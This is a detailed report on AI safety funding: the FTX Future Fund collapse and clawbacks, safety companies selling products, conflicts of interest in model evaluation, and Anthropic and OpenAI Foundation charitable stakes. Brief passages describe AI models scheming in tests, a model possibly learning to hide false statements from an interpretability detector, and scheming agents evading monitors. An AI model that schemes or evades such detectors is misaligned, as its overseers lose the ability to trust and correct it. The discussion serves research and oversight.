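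The Future Fund gave $20 million to AI, or 15% of its total. It gave more to effective altruism groups ($34 million) and to work on pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). The AI grants still exceeded the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2022. At the same pace, the Future Fund would have given AI about $60 million in a full year, more than the combined AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy listed for 2023.

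### Other people's judgement

The fund gave money in three ways. Its staff chose some recipients themselves, anybody could apply to an open call in March, and more than 100 regrantors had budgets to spend on projects they found. The table gives rounded totals up to June, and the averages and percentages are calculated from these.

| Method | Grants | Total | Average | To AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
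| Staff choices | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million | 7% |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 | $5 million | 19% |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million | 35% |

The staff put most of their grant money into a few large grants, including $15 million to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The regrantors spent less than half as much as the staff overall but gave more than twice as much to AI.

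A regrantor had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away, and sent each recommendation to the fund's staff. The staff checked each one for risks of harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, but otherwise largely trusted the regrantor's opinion of the project. They usually approved a grant within 72 hours. Regrantors were paid according to the amount and quality of their grants, and could earn more if the fund later backed a project they had been the first to support.

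One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant for Leach to work on biosecurity. Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer soon. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and he took the grant. More than 20 university students, most of them interested in AI safety, got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study.

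The fund also helped to start new projects. A regrantor directed $2 million to launch the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which paid a team to forecast long-term trends. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. The Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer programme to high-school students, received $5 million from the staff's own budget.

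The open call was less successful at finding founders. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Beckstead and his colleagues had hoped to hear from technology entrepreneurs who cared about the long-term future but were not yet working on it. Instead, most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's fields.

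This is weak evidence that few such founders existed, because the call was open for only three weeks. One reader of the update, who followed both effective altruism and crypto, wrote that he first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the deadline.

The fund reported that regranting did better, and that most of these grants went to people and projects it would not otherwise have known about. But the regrantors were people the fund already trusted, and it did not publish a list of them, so a stranger could not just write to one. Regranting probably reached friends of friends more often than people with no connections.

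The regranting programme also had drawbacks. More than half the regrantors had made no grants by June. The fund estimated that it would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring so much to the regrantor, so it made roughly $6 million of grants mainly on the regrantors' judgement. The Aceso Under Glass blog post *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes the fund's oversight as "some but not much" and mentions a grant for a memoir, presumably the $150,000 for Moncef Slaoui, who had led the American government's Covid vaccine programme.

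The fund planned to review the experiment systematically after it ended in October. But the fund collapsed a few weeks later, so the published results are mostly its own impressions from the first four months.

### November 2022

The fund's team resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The American Bankruptcy Institute dates both events to 11 November.

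In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They also wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded it. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

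The fund does not seem to have had an endowment that could cover the grants it still owed. It depended on new money from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, which stopped within days. Some researchers never received grants they had been promised, and others tried to repay money before a court could order them to.

### How the clawbacks worked

After an American company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can try to recover some payments it made in the two years before the filing, particularly if the company was already unable to pay its debts or made the payments as part of a fraud. A supplier who honestly sold the company something of equal value can usually keep the money, but a charity that received a gift has a weaker defence because it gave nothing comparable in return. Spending the gift doesn't reduce the claim, so a charity may have to repay a grant it has already spent on salaries.

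FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post from Open Philanthropy's legal team. FTX's lawyers decided that the smallest grants weren't worth the cost of recovering, although Molly, who wrote the post, knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

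Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, returned all $26,786,503 it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (Effective Ventures' *EV updates*). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. Stanford University agreed to return all its gifts from FTX. FTX's lawyers put the gifts at about $5.5 million, and the university said they were largely for pandemic research (Fortune, 2023).

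Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's nonprofit, could not return all of the roughly $4 million it had received because it had spent or committed nearly all of it before the collapse. According to Habryka, FTX's lawyers rejected an offer of a large part of Lightcone's remaining assets, made no counter-offer and sued. Lightcone said in its 2024 appeal for donations that it had returned about half of what it received and spent another 15% on legal fees. On a grant of $4 million, that is about $2 million returned and $600,000 in legal fees.

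Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, treating part of it as an advance on later gifts. Tallinn expected to pay only half of each future grant recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, so Lightcone would need $2.58 million in recommended grants to clear the advance.

A good deal of AI safety money therefore went to FTX's creditors, who by then were unlikely to lose much of the dollar value of their claims. In May 2024 the estate expected to pay most customers about 118% of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). The claims were valued at the low crypto prices of November 2022, so many customers ended up with less than if they had kept their coins. Some of the money went to hedge funds that had bought claims for a few cents on the dollar.

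The deadline for new clawback lawsuits in the American bankruptcy court passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should now be safe there if the estate had not sued them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. One recipient of a small grant commented on that post that they had waited for the deadline to pass before giving all the money to global health and poverty charities.

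### Who replaced the money

The best-documented losses are those of grantee organisations that survived, such as Lightcone. People who gave up a project or went back to an ordinary job had less reason to write about it publicly, so more work probably stopped than the public record shows.

Some grantees found other support. The prediction site Manifold Markets, in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million, was still operating in 2026 and won a grant through Lightcone Commons. Longview, which had received the fund's largest grant, later became one of the larger AI safety grantmakers.

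Lightcone fared worse. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively but had never paid for Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference campus in Berkeley. Lightcone bought the property for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million on renovation, and then owed $1 million a year in interest. After the collapse it cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave it $1 million, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Open Philanthropy declined to pay towards Lightcone's settlement with FTX.

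The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations more than doubled in 2023, but it isn't clear how much of the increase was a response to FTX. Even if all of it was, the extra $24 million is less than a fifth of what the Future Fund committed in its first four months.

### Fraud or concentration

Many people concluded that AI safety organisations should spread their funding among more donors. Lightcone's history supports this, but also shows that a few donors may not be enough. Lightcone had three main funders in 2022. The Future Fund collapsed, and Good Ventures later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Tallinn continued to give, but half of his new grants went towards repaying the advance. By Lightcone's rough estimate, these changes left it with about a sixth of its former funding, although the people who had recommended its grants still thought well of its work.

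The other view is that FTX was a fraud, so its failure is weak evidence about large donors in general. Transformer quotes Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, making this argument about a much larger expected source of donations, the staff of Anthropic. He said that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. He is probably right about most donors. If an honest donor lost a fortune, grantees would normally lose only their future grants and keep the money already paid.

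Grantees can lose funding even when their donor has committed no fraud. Good Ventures stopped supporting several fields in 2024 because its owners changed their priorities. Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on crypto prices, so he might have had to cut his giving sharply even if he had been honest. The fraud explains the clawbacks and the prison sentence, but the shortage of replacement money is better explained by the small number of donors on that scale.

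Another question is whether grantees should have known better. After the resignations, former Alameda staff wrote that many of them had left in 2018 after falling out with Bankman-Fried. Some described poor financial controls, though they disagreed about the details. Habryka had warned people that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, but says nobody he talked to expected large-scale fraud.

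He accepted the grants anyway. He thought that taking Bankman-Fried's money left more of other donors' money for good causes, and that FTX would give Lightcone more freedom. His reasoning made sense for a single grantee, since refusing would have cost Lightcone a great deal and done little to expose Bankman-Fried. It helps explain why the warnings had so little effect. Effective Ventures says that an independent investigation found no evidence that its staff or leaders knew about the fraud.

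### Changes since the collapse

Effective Ventures introduced new financial checks and planned to turn its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, into independent organisations, which would make a future claim against one less likely to threaten the others. Lightcone sought donations from the public, and at one point in its 2024 appeal had raised $1.6 million towards a $2 million goal.

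AI safety funding remained concentrated for several years. The Future Fund had been the most serious alternative to Open Philanthropy, and without it the field depended more on Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy was still by far the largest funder when it published its appeal for more funders in October 2025, almost three years after the collapse.

Regranting survived on a smaller scale, through Manifund's regrantors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators. The speculators' budgets for 2026 totalled roughly $16 million to $20 million. The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors and recommenders to spend in six months.

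## AI safety companies that sell a product

The Future Fund's grantees lost their donor within days. A founder who doesn't want to depend on donors can start a company, raise money from investors and sell safety work to customers.

A company can usually raise more money than a charity and can offer its staff shares. Both help it recruit people who often have offers from frontier laboratories. Its founders also avoid waiting for a grant decision, although finding investors takes time too, as it did for Hassabis.

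The argument for forming a company to raise capital was stronger a few years ago. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $150 million from investors in February 2026. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution slightly more that summer, and its call for founders, which is open to both companies and charities, now offers $20 million to more than $200 million to organisations that are ready to grow. But very few donors can make grants that large, whereas a company that one venture fund rejects can try dozens of others.

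Some charitable funders also find companies awkward to support. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026, they partly blamed institutional friction over grants to for-profits and individuals, according to Manifund. Others are used to supporting companies, such as Halcyon Futures, which helps start safety organisations and makes venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more.

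### Who would have to pay

A safety company that takes venture capital needs sales that keep growing. Investors valued Irregular, which tests whether AI models can hack into computer systems, at $450 million in 2025. If they want it to be worth ten times as much, and buyers pay about ten times a company's annual revenue, Irregular would need sales of $450 million a year. If five laboratories were its only customers, they would have to pay an average of $90 million each a year.

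Laboratories could afford that. For Anthropic, $90 million a year would be about 0.2% of its recent spending on computing and infrastructure. But laboratories employ their own safety researchers, so they would need a reason to buy so much from outsiders. Safety companies therefore tend to look for customers among businesses that use AI as well.

Businesses that buy AI safety products pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. A firm may well buy software that monitors its coding agent, for example, because the agent could delete its database. Research on whether some future model would deceive its developers could benefit everybody, so no single firm has much reason to pay for it. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns founders that even in a for-profit, "revenue won’t necessarily track the impact you care about".

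### Four companies

None of the founders below paid for their company out of a fortune. They had research records or earlier experience of start-ups.

| Company | Founders' backgrounds | Money from investors | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, London, 2022 | Connor Leahy and Sid Black, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI; Gabriel Alfour, a software engineer | About $10 million, by an outside estimate | Speech transcription, then tools for building AI software |
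| Irregular, Israel, 2023 | Dan Lahav, an AI researcher at IBM; Omer Nevo, from Google | $80 million | Security tests for laboratories |
| Apollo Research, London, 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn, a machine learning researcher; Lee Sharkey, from Conjecture; and others | Undisclosed | Tests for laboratories, monitoring of AI agents |
| Goodfire, San Francisco, 2024 | Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, from a recruitment start-up; Tom McGrath, from Google DeepMind | About $207 million | Tools for understanding and changing models |

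Conjecture's backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe; Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence; and Sam Bankman-Fried. The company began with theoretical work on alignment and with interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Within about a year it had turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI out of parts that reason in steps a person can follow. The founders had become pessimistic about their first approach, and there is no sign that investors demanded the change. Conjecture's transcription product is a clearer case of work done for money, since it had little to do with safety. There is no public sign that it ever paid for the research.

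Goodfire sells tools and research for understanding how AI models work internally, an area Conjecture had moved away from. Its investors include the venture firms Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and B Capital, as well as Anthropic, which invested $1 million in 2025. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has used Goodfire's methods to detect personal information in messages to an AI agent. The Arc Institute, a biology research centre, worked with Goodfire to find out what a model trained on DNA had learned.

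In 2026 Goodfire put more emphasis on using interpretability to shape models during training. In one project, its researchers built a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a false statement, and rewarded the model when the detector found none. Some safety researchers think this is dangerous, because the model may learn to hide the signs and keep making false statements. Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Goodfire's researchers answered that they ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not change. This makes the detector harder to evade, but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise.

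Irregular, first called Pattern Labs, changed the least because customers already wanted its research. A model that can break into networks endangers the public and could also embarrass or harm the company that sells it. Sequoia and Redpoint led Irregular's funding, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its tests in the reports they publish with new models.

### Apollo's move from grants to shares

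Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. For its first two and a half years it was a project of a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives a project's grants and handles its administration. During that time, its donors included Open Philanthropy, which gave it startup funding, and the foundation of the German investor Jan Beckers.

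Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its tests was growing fast and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, and that it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market. A separate product team would build tools that let companies watch and control AI coding agents. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round. Nine other investors joined, including Macroscopic, the safety funder that had also invested in Anthropic's first two rounds. By May, Apollo had an office in San Francisco and was hiring for its monitoring work.

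Apollo's move from a nonprofit to a company raised a smaller version of the problem OpenAI faced, since a charity cannot give its property to a company whose owners may profit from it. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the research and software it wanted to move, and paid the nonprofit that price. Apollo says it had been telling foundations since 2023 that it might make this change. The nonprofit is meant to spend its remaining money on the same mission, for instance by helping others learn to test models.

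Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. The board currently has three seats, so he can object to a decision, but the other two directors can outvote him. On a six-seat board, the two mission directors would need two more votes for a majority. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, can elect most of that company's directors.

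Luthien, another safety organisation that is becoming a public benefit corporation, protects its founders' voting power by giving their shares seven votes each. If every other share has one vote, the founders keep a majority while they own more than an eighth of the company. Luthien's charter also allows for a mission director, but it has not appointed one and has set no deadline for doing so, so its mission is protected only while the founders care about it.

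### Testing the companies that pay you

A laboratory that hires a tester decides how much access to give, how long the tests may last and whether to hire the tester again. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky bonds whose issuers were paying them. AI testers may be under more pressure to please their clients, because there are few frontier laboratories. A tester with five customers could lose a fifth of its income over one harsh report, while an accounting firm with a thousand clients can absorb the loss of one.

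Commercial ties can also extend to research. In 2025, Apollo worked with OpenAI on training models to scheme less, then measured how well the training worked. It was well qualified to do both, but it had a stake in the result. Macroscopic, one of Apollo's shareholders, may also have an interest if it still owns Anthropic shares.

Nonprofits face the same problem. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch now asks whether each paid project will deepen understanding of AI, whether the results can be public, and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence. It sometimes accepts projects whose results can't be public, such as sensitive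 work for governments.

Apollo Research's main reply is that it keeps more than one kind of income. Philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and some of its research, so it doesn't need a customer for everything it studies. It has also published norms on conflicts of interest. In September 2026 it set out principles for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a laboratory with the same access as employees. These testers would check particular safety claims and publicly report their findings.

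Public reports would help, because a tester who has promised to publish cannot quietly soften a finding. But even testers who took no money from laboratories would depend on them for access. METR, for example, refuses funding from laboratories but accepts free use of their models.

Apollo argues that evaluators should be embedded in laboratories because testing a finished model comes too late. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument, but adopting the proposal would also create a lot of work for Apollo. A laboratory might find it harder to dismiss a team that had worked inside it for a year, although the team might also come to share the laboratory's views. One remedy would be for laboratories to pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the testers.

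Some evidence suggests that Apollo is willing to displease a laboratory. In 2025 it advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed more than previous models in its tests, and Anthropic published the advice. But Apollo did not yet have shareholders, and Anthropic fixed the model before release, so the advice caused little disruption. Objecting to a finished model a week before launch would be a harder test.

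### Shares for bed nets

Donors who invest in safety companies have a different conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving funds groups that do research and advocacy on AI policy. If those groups persuade a government to require testing or monitoring, the companies that sell such services become more valuable. If Coefficient owned shares in those companies, it would profit from laws its grantees had campaigned for.

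On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that when it invests in companies, it will immediately donate any shares, or rights to future shares, so that it keeps no financial interest in the companies. By default, the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Coefficient expects to make several such investments over the coming years, although grants will remain its main method. According to Manifund, the charity's page gives an expected total of hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, with the caution that the shares' value is uncertain.

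Suppose Coefficient pays $20 million for 10% of a company that monitors AI agents and donates the shares to a malaria charity the same day. One of Coefficient's policy grantees then campaigns for a law that makes monitoring compulsory. The law passes, and someone buys the company for $1 billion. The charity gets $100 million if its stake has not been diluted, and Coefficient gets nothing.

The weak point is that Coefficient already gives the charity a lot of money. In August 2026 it announced $212 million for the charity's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the charity received $100 million from the sale of shares, Coefficient could reduce a later grant by the same amount and spend the difference on something else, including AI. That would restore part of Coefficient's interest in the company's share price. The effect is indirect and might take years,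 so it is unlikely to influence a programme officer deciding on a policy grant. Coefficient has also said it may reconsider who receives the shares.

The new rule goes further than Moskovitz and Tuna did with their Anthropic stake. They moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents*. But any return was to go back into their philanthropy, so they still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rises. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, cited the stake when he alleged that METR's reviews of Anthropic were compromised, because the couple's money helps to support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without checking it. The October rule would not address his allegation, since it covers only Coefficient's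 future investments.

Coefficient also keeps its ordinary influence when it gives away the shares. It still chooses which companies get money, so a founder who hopes for a second investment has the same reason to please it as a charity that hopes for a renewed grant. Founders may gain some freedom, though, because a charity that buys mosquito nets is unlikely to tell an AI company how to run its research, whereas a venture fund with a board seat might.

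### Where the work went

Apollo moved most clearly towards what customers buy when it took investors' money and began building a product that monitors coding agents. Its interpretability research had ended earlier. In 2025, while Apollo still relied on grants, Sharkey and two colleagues took that work to Goodfire, which could sell it. Goodfire has since put more effort into changing models, which more customers want than an explanation of how models work. Irregular's work was already close to what customers buy.

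People who welcome safety companies selling products can point out that a safety tool does no good until somebody uses it. Customers complain quickly when a monitor misses something or raises too many false alarms, whereas a nonprofit can work for years without such feedback. Agents used by real companies also misbehave in ways that researchers would not think to test. And sales can pay for far more engineers than a first grant could.

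The main argument against safety companies selling products is that it leaves fewer people to do the research that can't be sold. Few people can do safety research well, and those improving a product for this year's agents are not studying next year's models. Tuna has made a related point about philanthropy in general, telling Stanford PACS that its advantage is the freedom to take risks, since "businesses answer to shareholders". Apollo seems to accept part of this argument, as it still relies on donors for some of its research.

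Apollo says it chooses products whose lessons should carry over to much more capable systems. That may be true of the software that records and interrupts what an agent does, but it is less obvious for software that detects bad behaviour. A careless agent that deletes the wrong files doesn't try to hide it, but a scheming agent would. A monitor could therefore satisfy customers and still fail to detect scheming, the problem Apollo was founded to study.

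Hobbhahn gave a reason to worry about this when he testified to the US Senate in the autumn of 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and urged action before models learn to hide deception. A company that sells such tools had some reason not to say so, though it also stands to gain if governments pay for better ones. To find out whether its monitors would catch a deceptive model, Apollo would have to keep testing them against models trained to evade them. Customers whose agents only make careless mistakes have little reason to pay for those tests, so the money would probably have to come from donors.

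## Laboratory shares as a source of safety grants

Apollo and most safety nonprofits still need donors for research that customers won't buy. Some of the richest potential donors now own shares in the laboratories. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised a large part of their shares to charity, and a charity owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Giving away 1% of these holdings would provide more than twice what the field's main funders expect to spend in 2026. But the money would often go to people whose job is to test, criticise or help regulate the companies it came from.

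### Seven founders and 80%

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei announced that he and Anthropic's six other co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). He wrote that rich people had an obligation to help solve this problem.

The following month investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Forbes estimated that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, a figure that Transformer used to work out what the pledge was worth:

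$380 billion × 1.8% × 80% × 7 founders = $38.3 billion

That is about 38 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

In November Anthropic listed at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If the founders had still held 1.8% each, their pledge of 80% would have been worth $151 billion. Each held only about 1.3%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Together they had roughly 1.69 billion shares, and 80% of those were worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic had issued many new shares since February, although the Forbes estimate may also have been too high. This dilution didn't make the founders poorer, because buyers paid for most of the new shares. But multiplying an old percentage by a new valuation gives too large a sum, in this case by $39 billion.

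Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. Giving away their shares would cause them to lose little control of Anthropic. The founders' company, which has 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, keeps each founder as a member as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help decide how the founders' company votes.

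### Four dollars for one

Until 2026, most employees owned valuable shares that they could not sell. In February, Anthropic opened a tender offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares while the company was still private, but buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers. Anyone who sold in order to donate quickly received a price based on a valuation one quarter of that at the later stock-market listing.

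Anthropic's IPO raised $91.6 billion for the company and about $2 billion for existing shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Anthropic matches its employees' pledges of shares to charity at 3:1 for longer-serving staff and 1:1 for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch reporting. Early employees could reportedly pledge up to half of their shares, while Anthropic later advertised a limit of a quarter.

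Suppose an early employee and a recent one each own shares worth $4 million, and both pledge as much as they can. The early employee gives $2 million and Anthropic adds $6 million, so charities get $8 million. The recent employee gives $1 million and Anthropic adds $1 million, so charities get $2 million.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the scheme, according to The New Indian Express's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If 3:1 and 1:1 are the only matching rates, about $15 billion of the pledges came from people on the 3:1 rate. With the match, those people, a fairly small group who joined early, would direct about $60 billion of the combined $76 billion.

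Many of these gifts will pass through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with at least one provider, Daffy. American law sets no deadline for these funds to pay the money out to charities. The shares Anthropic adds carry no voting rights.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3% of the company, for the match, so other shareholders bear its cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors the accounting expense before the listing.

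Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is itself a company, so the shares have not yet left Anthropic's control. The fund may give to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, but Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic's main example of a problem the fund might address is the effect of AI on workers.

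| Source | Shares | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | Anthropic |
| Company match | over 550 million | $46 billion | Mostly the employee |
| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | The employee |
| **Total** | **about 3 billion** | **$248 billion** | |

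The number of staff shares is TechCrunch's $23 billion figure divided by the share price it used, about $95. The total is about 18% of the company, close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20%. It may include some shares twice, because founders may also have joined the matching scheme.

### From a fortune to a yearly budget

AI safety organisations will receive far less than $248 billion, and most of that money will arrive slowly, if at all. The founders' pledge shows how quickly the sum shrinks. The last three steps in the table use invented but plausible assumptions.

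| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| 1.8% each at $1.5 trillion | $151 billion |
| 1.3% each, after dilution | $112 billion |
| The share price halves | $56 billion |
| The founders pay evenly over 20 years | $2.8 billion a year |
| A tenth goes to AI safety | $280 million a year |

The same last three steps would turn February's $38 billion into about $96 million a year, roughly what Macroscopic and Astralis each expect to give in 2026.

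Anthropic's share price could easily fall a long way, or rise instead. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell 13% on the second. By the third close they were at $87.64, and the founders' pledge had lost about $13 billion in two trading days. Charities that plan to hire based on a pledge face this risk until someone sells the shares.

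Anthropic's founders may take more than twenty years to give away the $112 billion they have pledged. American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be $5.6 billion on that sum. Donor-advised funds have no such minimum, and founders who keep their shares have no deadline. Coefficient, with two willing donors and a large staff, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. At that average rate, the founders' pledge would last more than 150 years. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years because they are busy, though he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

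The belief that transformative AI is close has made Coefficient hurry, and it might do the same to Anthropic's people. It might also leave them no time to think about grants. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

The share of the founders' donations that goes to AI safety matters most to this estimate and is the hardest part to predict. Amodei presented the pledge mainly as an answer to inequality. Coefficient gave roughly a third of its money to AI safety in 2025. If the founders did the same, instead of giving a tenth, the $280 million would become more than $900 million a year, nearly matching Coefficient's plans for 2026.

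### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation received its OpenAI shares when the company restructured in 2025, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to honour a pledge. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a local news briefing, puts the stake at about 26%, worth roughly $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation of March 2026.

The foundation has three programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. It is also developing its work on the economic effects of AI into a separate programme. AI resilience covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so research on model safety shares that budget with three other fields.

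The foundation's large figures refer to very different things. The table combines those in Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) with later figures from Manifund.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Long-term commitment to curing disease and AI resilience | $25 billion |
| One-year goal, all programmes | at least $1 billion |
| Announced by late September 2026 | $815 million |
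| Approved in grant agreements | over $750 million |
| Paid to recipients | nearly $200 million |
| AI resilience grants "being finalised" since June | over $130 million |
| AI resilience grants on a published list by 1 November | none |

The one-year goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation can meet it without paying out $1 billion. A gap between approval and payment is normal because most large grants are paid in instalments. The delay in naming recipients is harder to explain. More than four months after the foundation said it was finalising the AI resilience grants, it had still not said who would get them. The programme had three publicly named staff, and in August the foundation called the team "still small". In June it was also still looking for an executive director. By September it had paid out less than 0.1% of the value of its stake, and outsiders cannot tell how much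 of that went to AI safety.

Applicants can't do much to speed this up, because the foundation doesn't take applications for AI safety work. It has, however, hired people who know the field's other funders. Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, joined in July, and the head of the foundation's life sciences programme came from Coefficient.

### Paying the people who check you

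Laboratories increasingly need outsiders to confirm that their models are safe. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that Anthropic's employees could be "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviews.

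A nonprofit that reviews a laboratory and receives gifts from its shareholders might soften a report in the hope of another gift, or avoid subjects that donors dislike, even if no donor asks it to. For example, an Anthropic employee might have $5 million of shares in a donor-advised fund and another $5 million of their own. If a harsh report cuts the share price by 10%, the employee loses $500,000, and so does the fund that might have paid for the next report. A nonprofit that expects money from unsold Anthropic shares therefore has a small stake in the company's success.

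The conflict of interest is more direct at OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and all but one of the foundation's directors also vote on the company's board. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. If a grantee found a serious danger in an OpenAI model, the finding could reduce the value of the foundation's OpenAI shares, the one asset that pays for the grant.

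Organisations have responded with quite different rules. Transformer reported the rules for METR, Epoch AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in March 2026, and the rule for Astralis comes from Manifund.

| Organisation | Money from laboratories | Money from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses gifts from executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
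| Epoch AI | Accepts | No restriction reported |
| Astralis | Refuses money from major AI companies | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses money from developers of frontier AI | Refuses for now |

METR says it has been much stricter in practice than its rule requires and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch relies on the conditions it sets for each paid project. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from laboratory staff.

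If an ordinary Anthropic engineer offered $1 million each to Astralis, Tarbell, METR and Epoch, Astralis and Tarbell would refuse. METR's written rule would allow the gift unless the engineer worked with METR on major risk decisions, and Epoch would have no stated reason to refuse. But the rules mention companies, executives and employees, not shareholders. An engineer who left Anthropic with $50 million of shares would have the same financial interest in the company and might face fewer restrictions.

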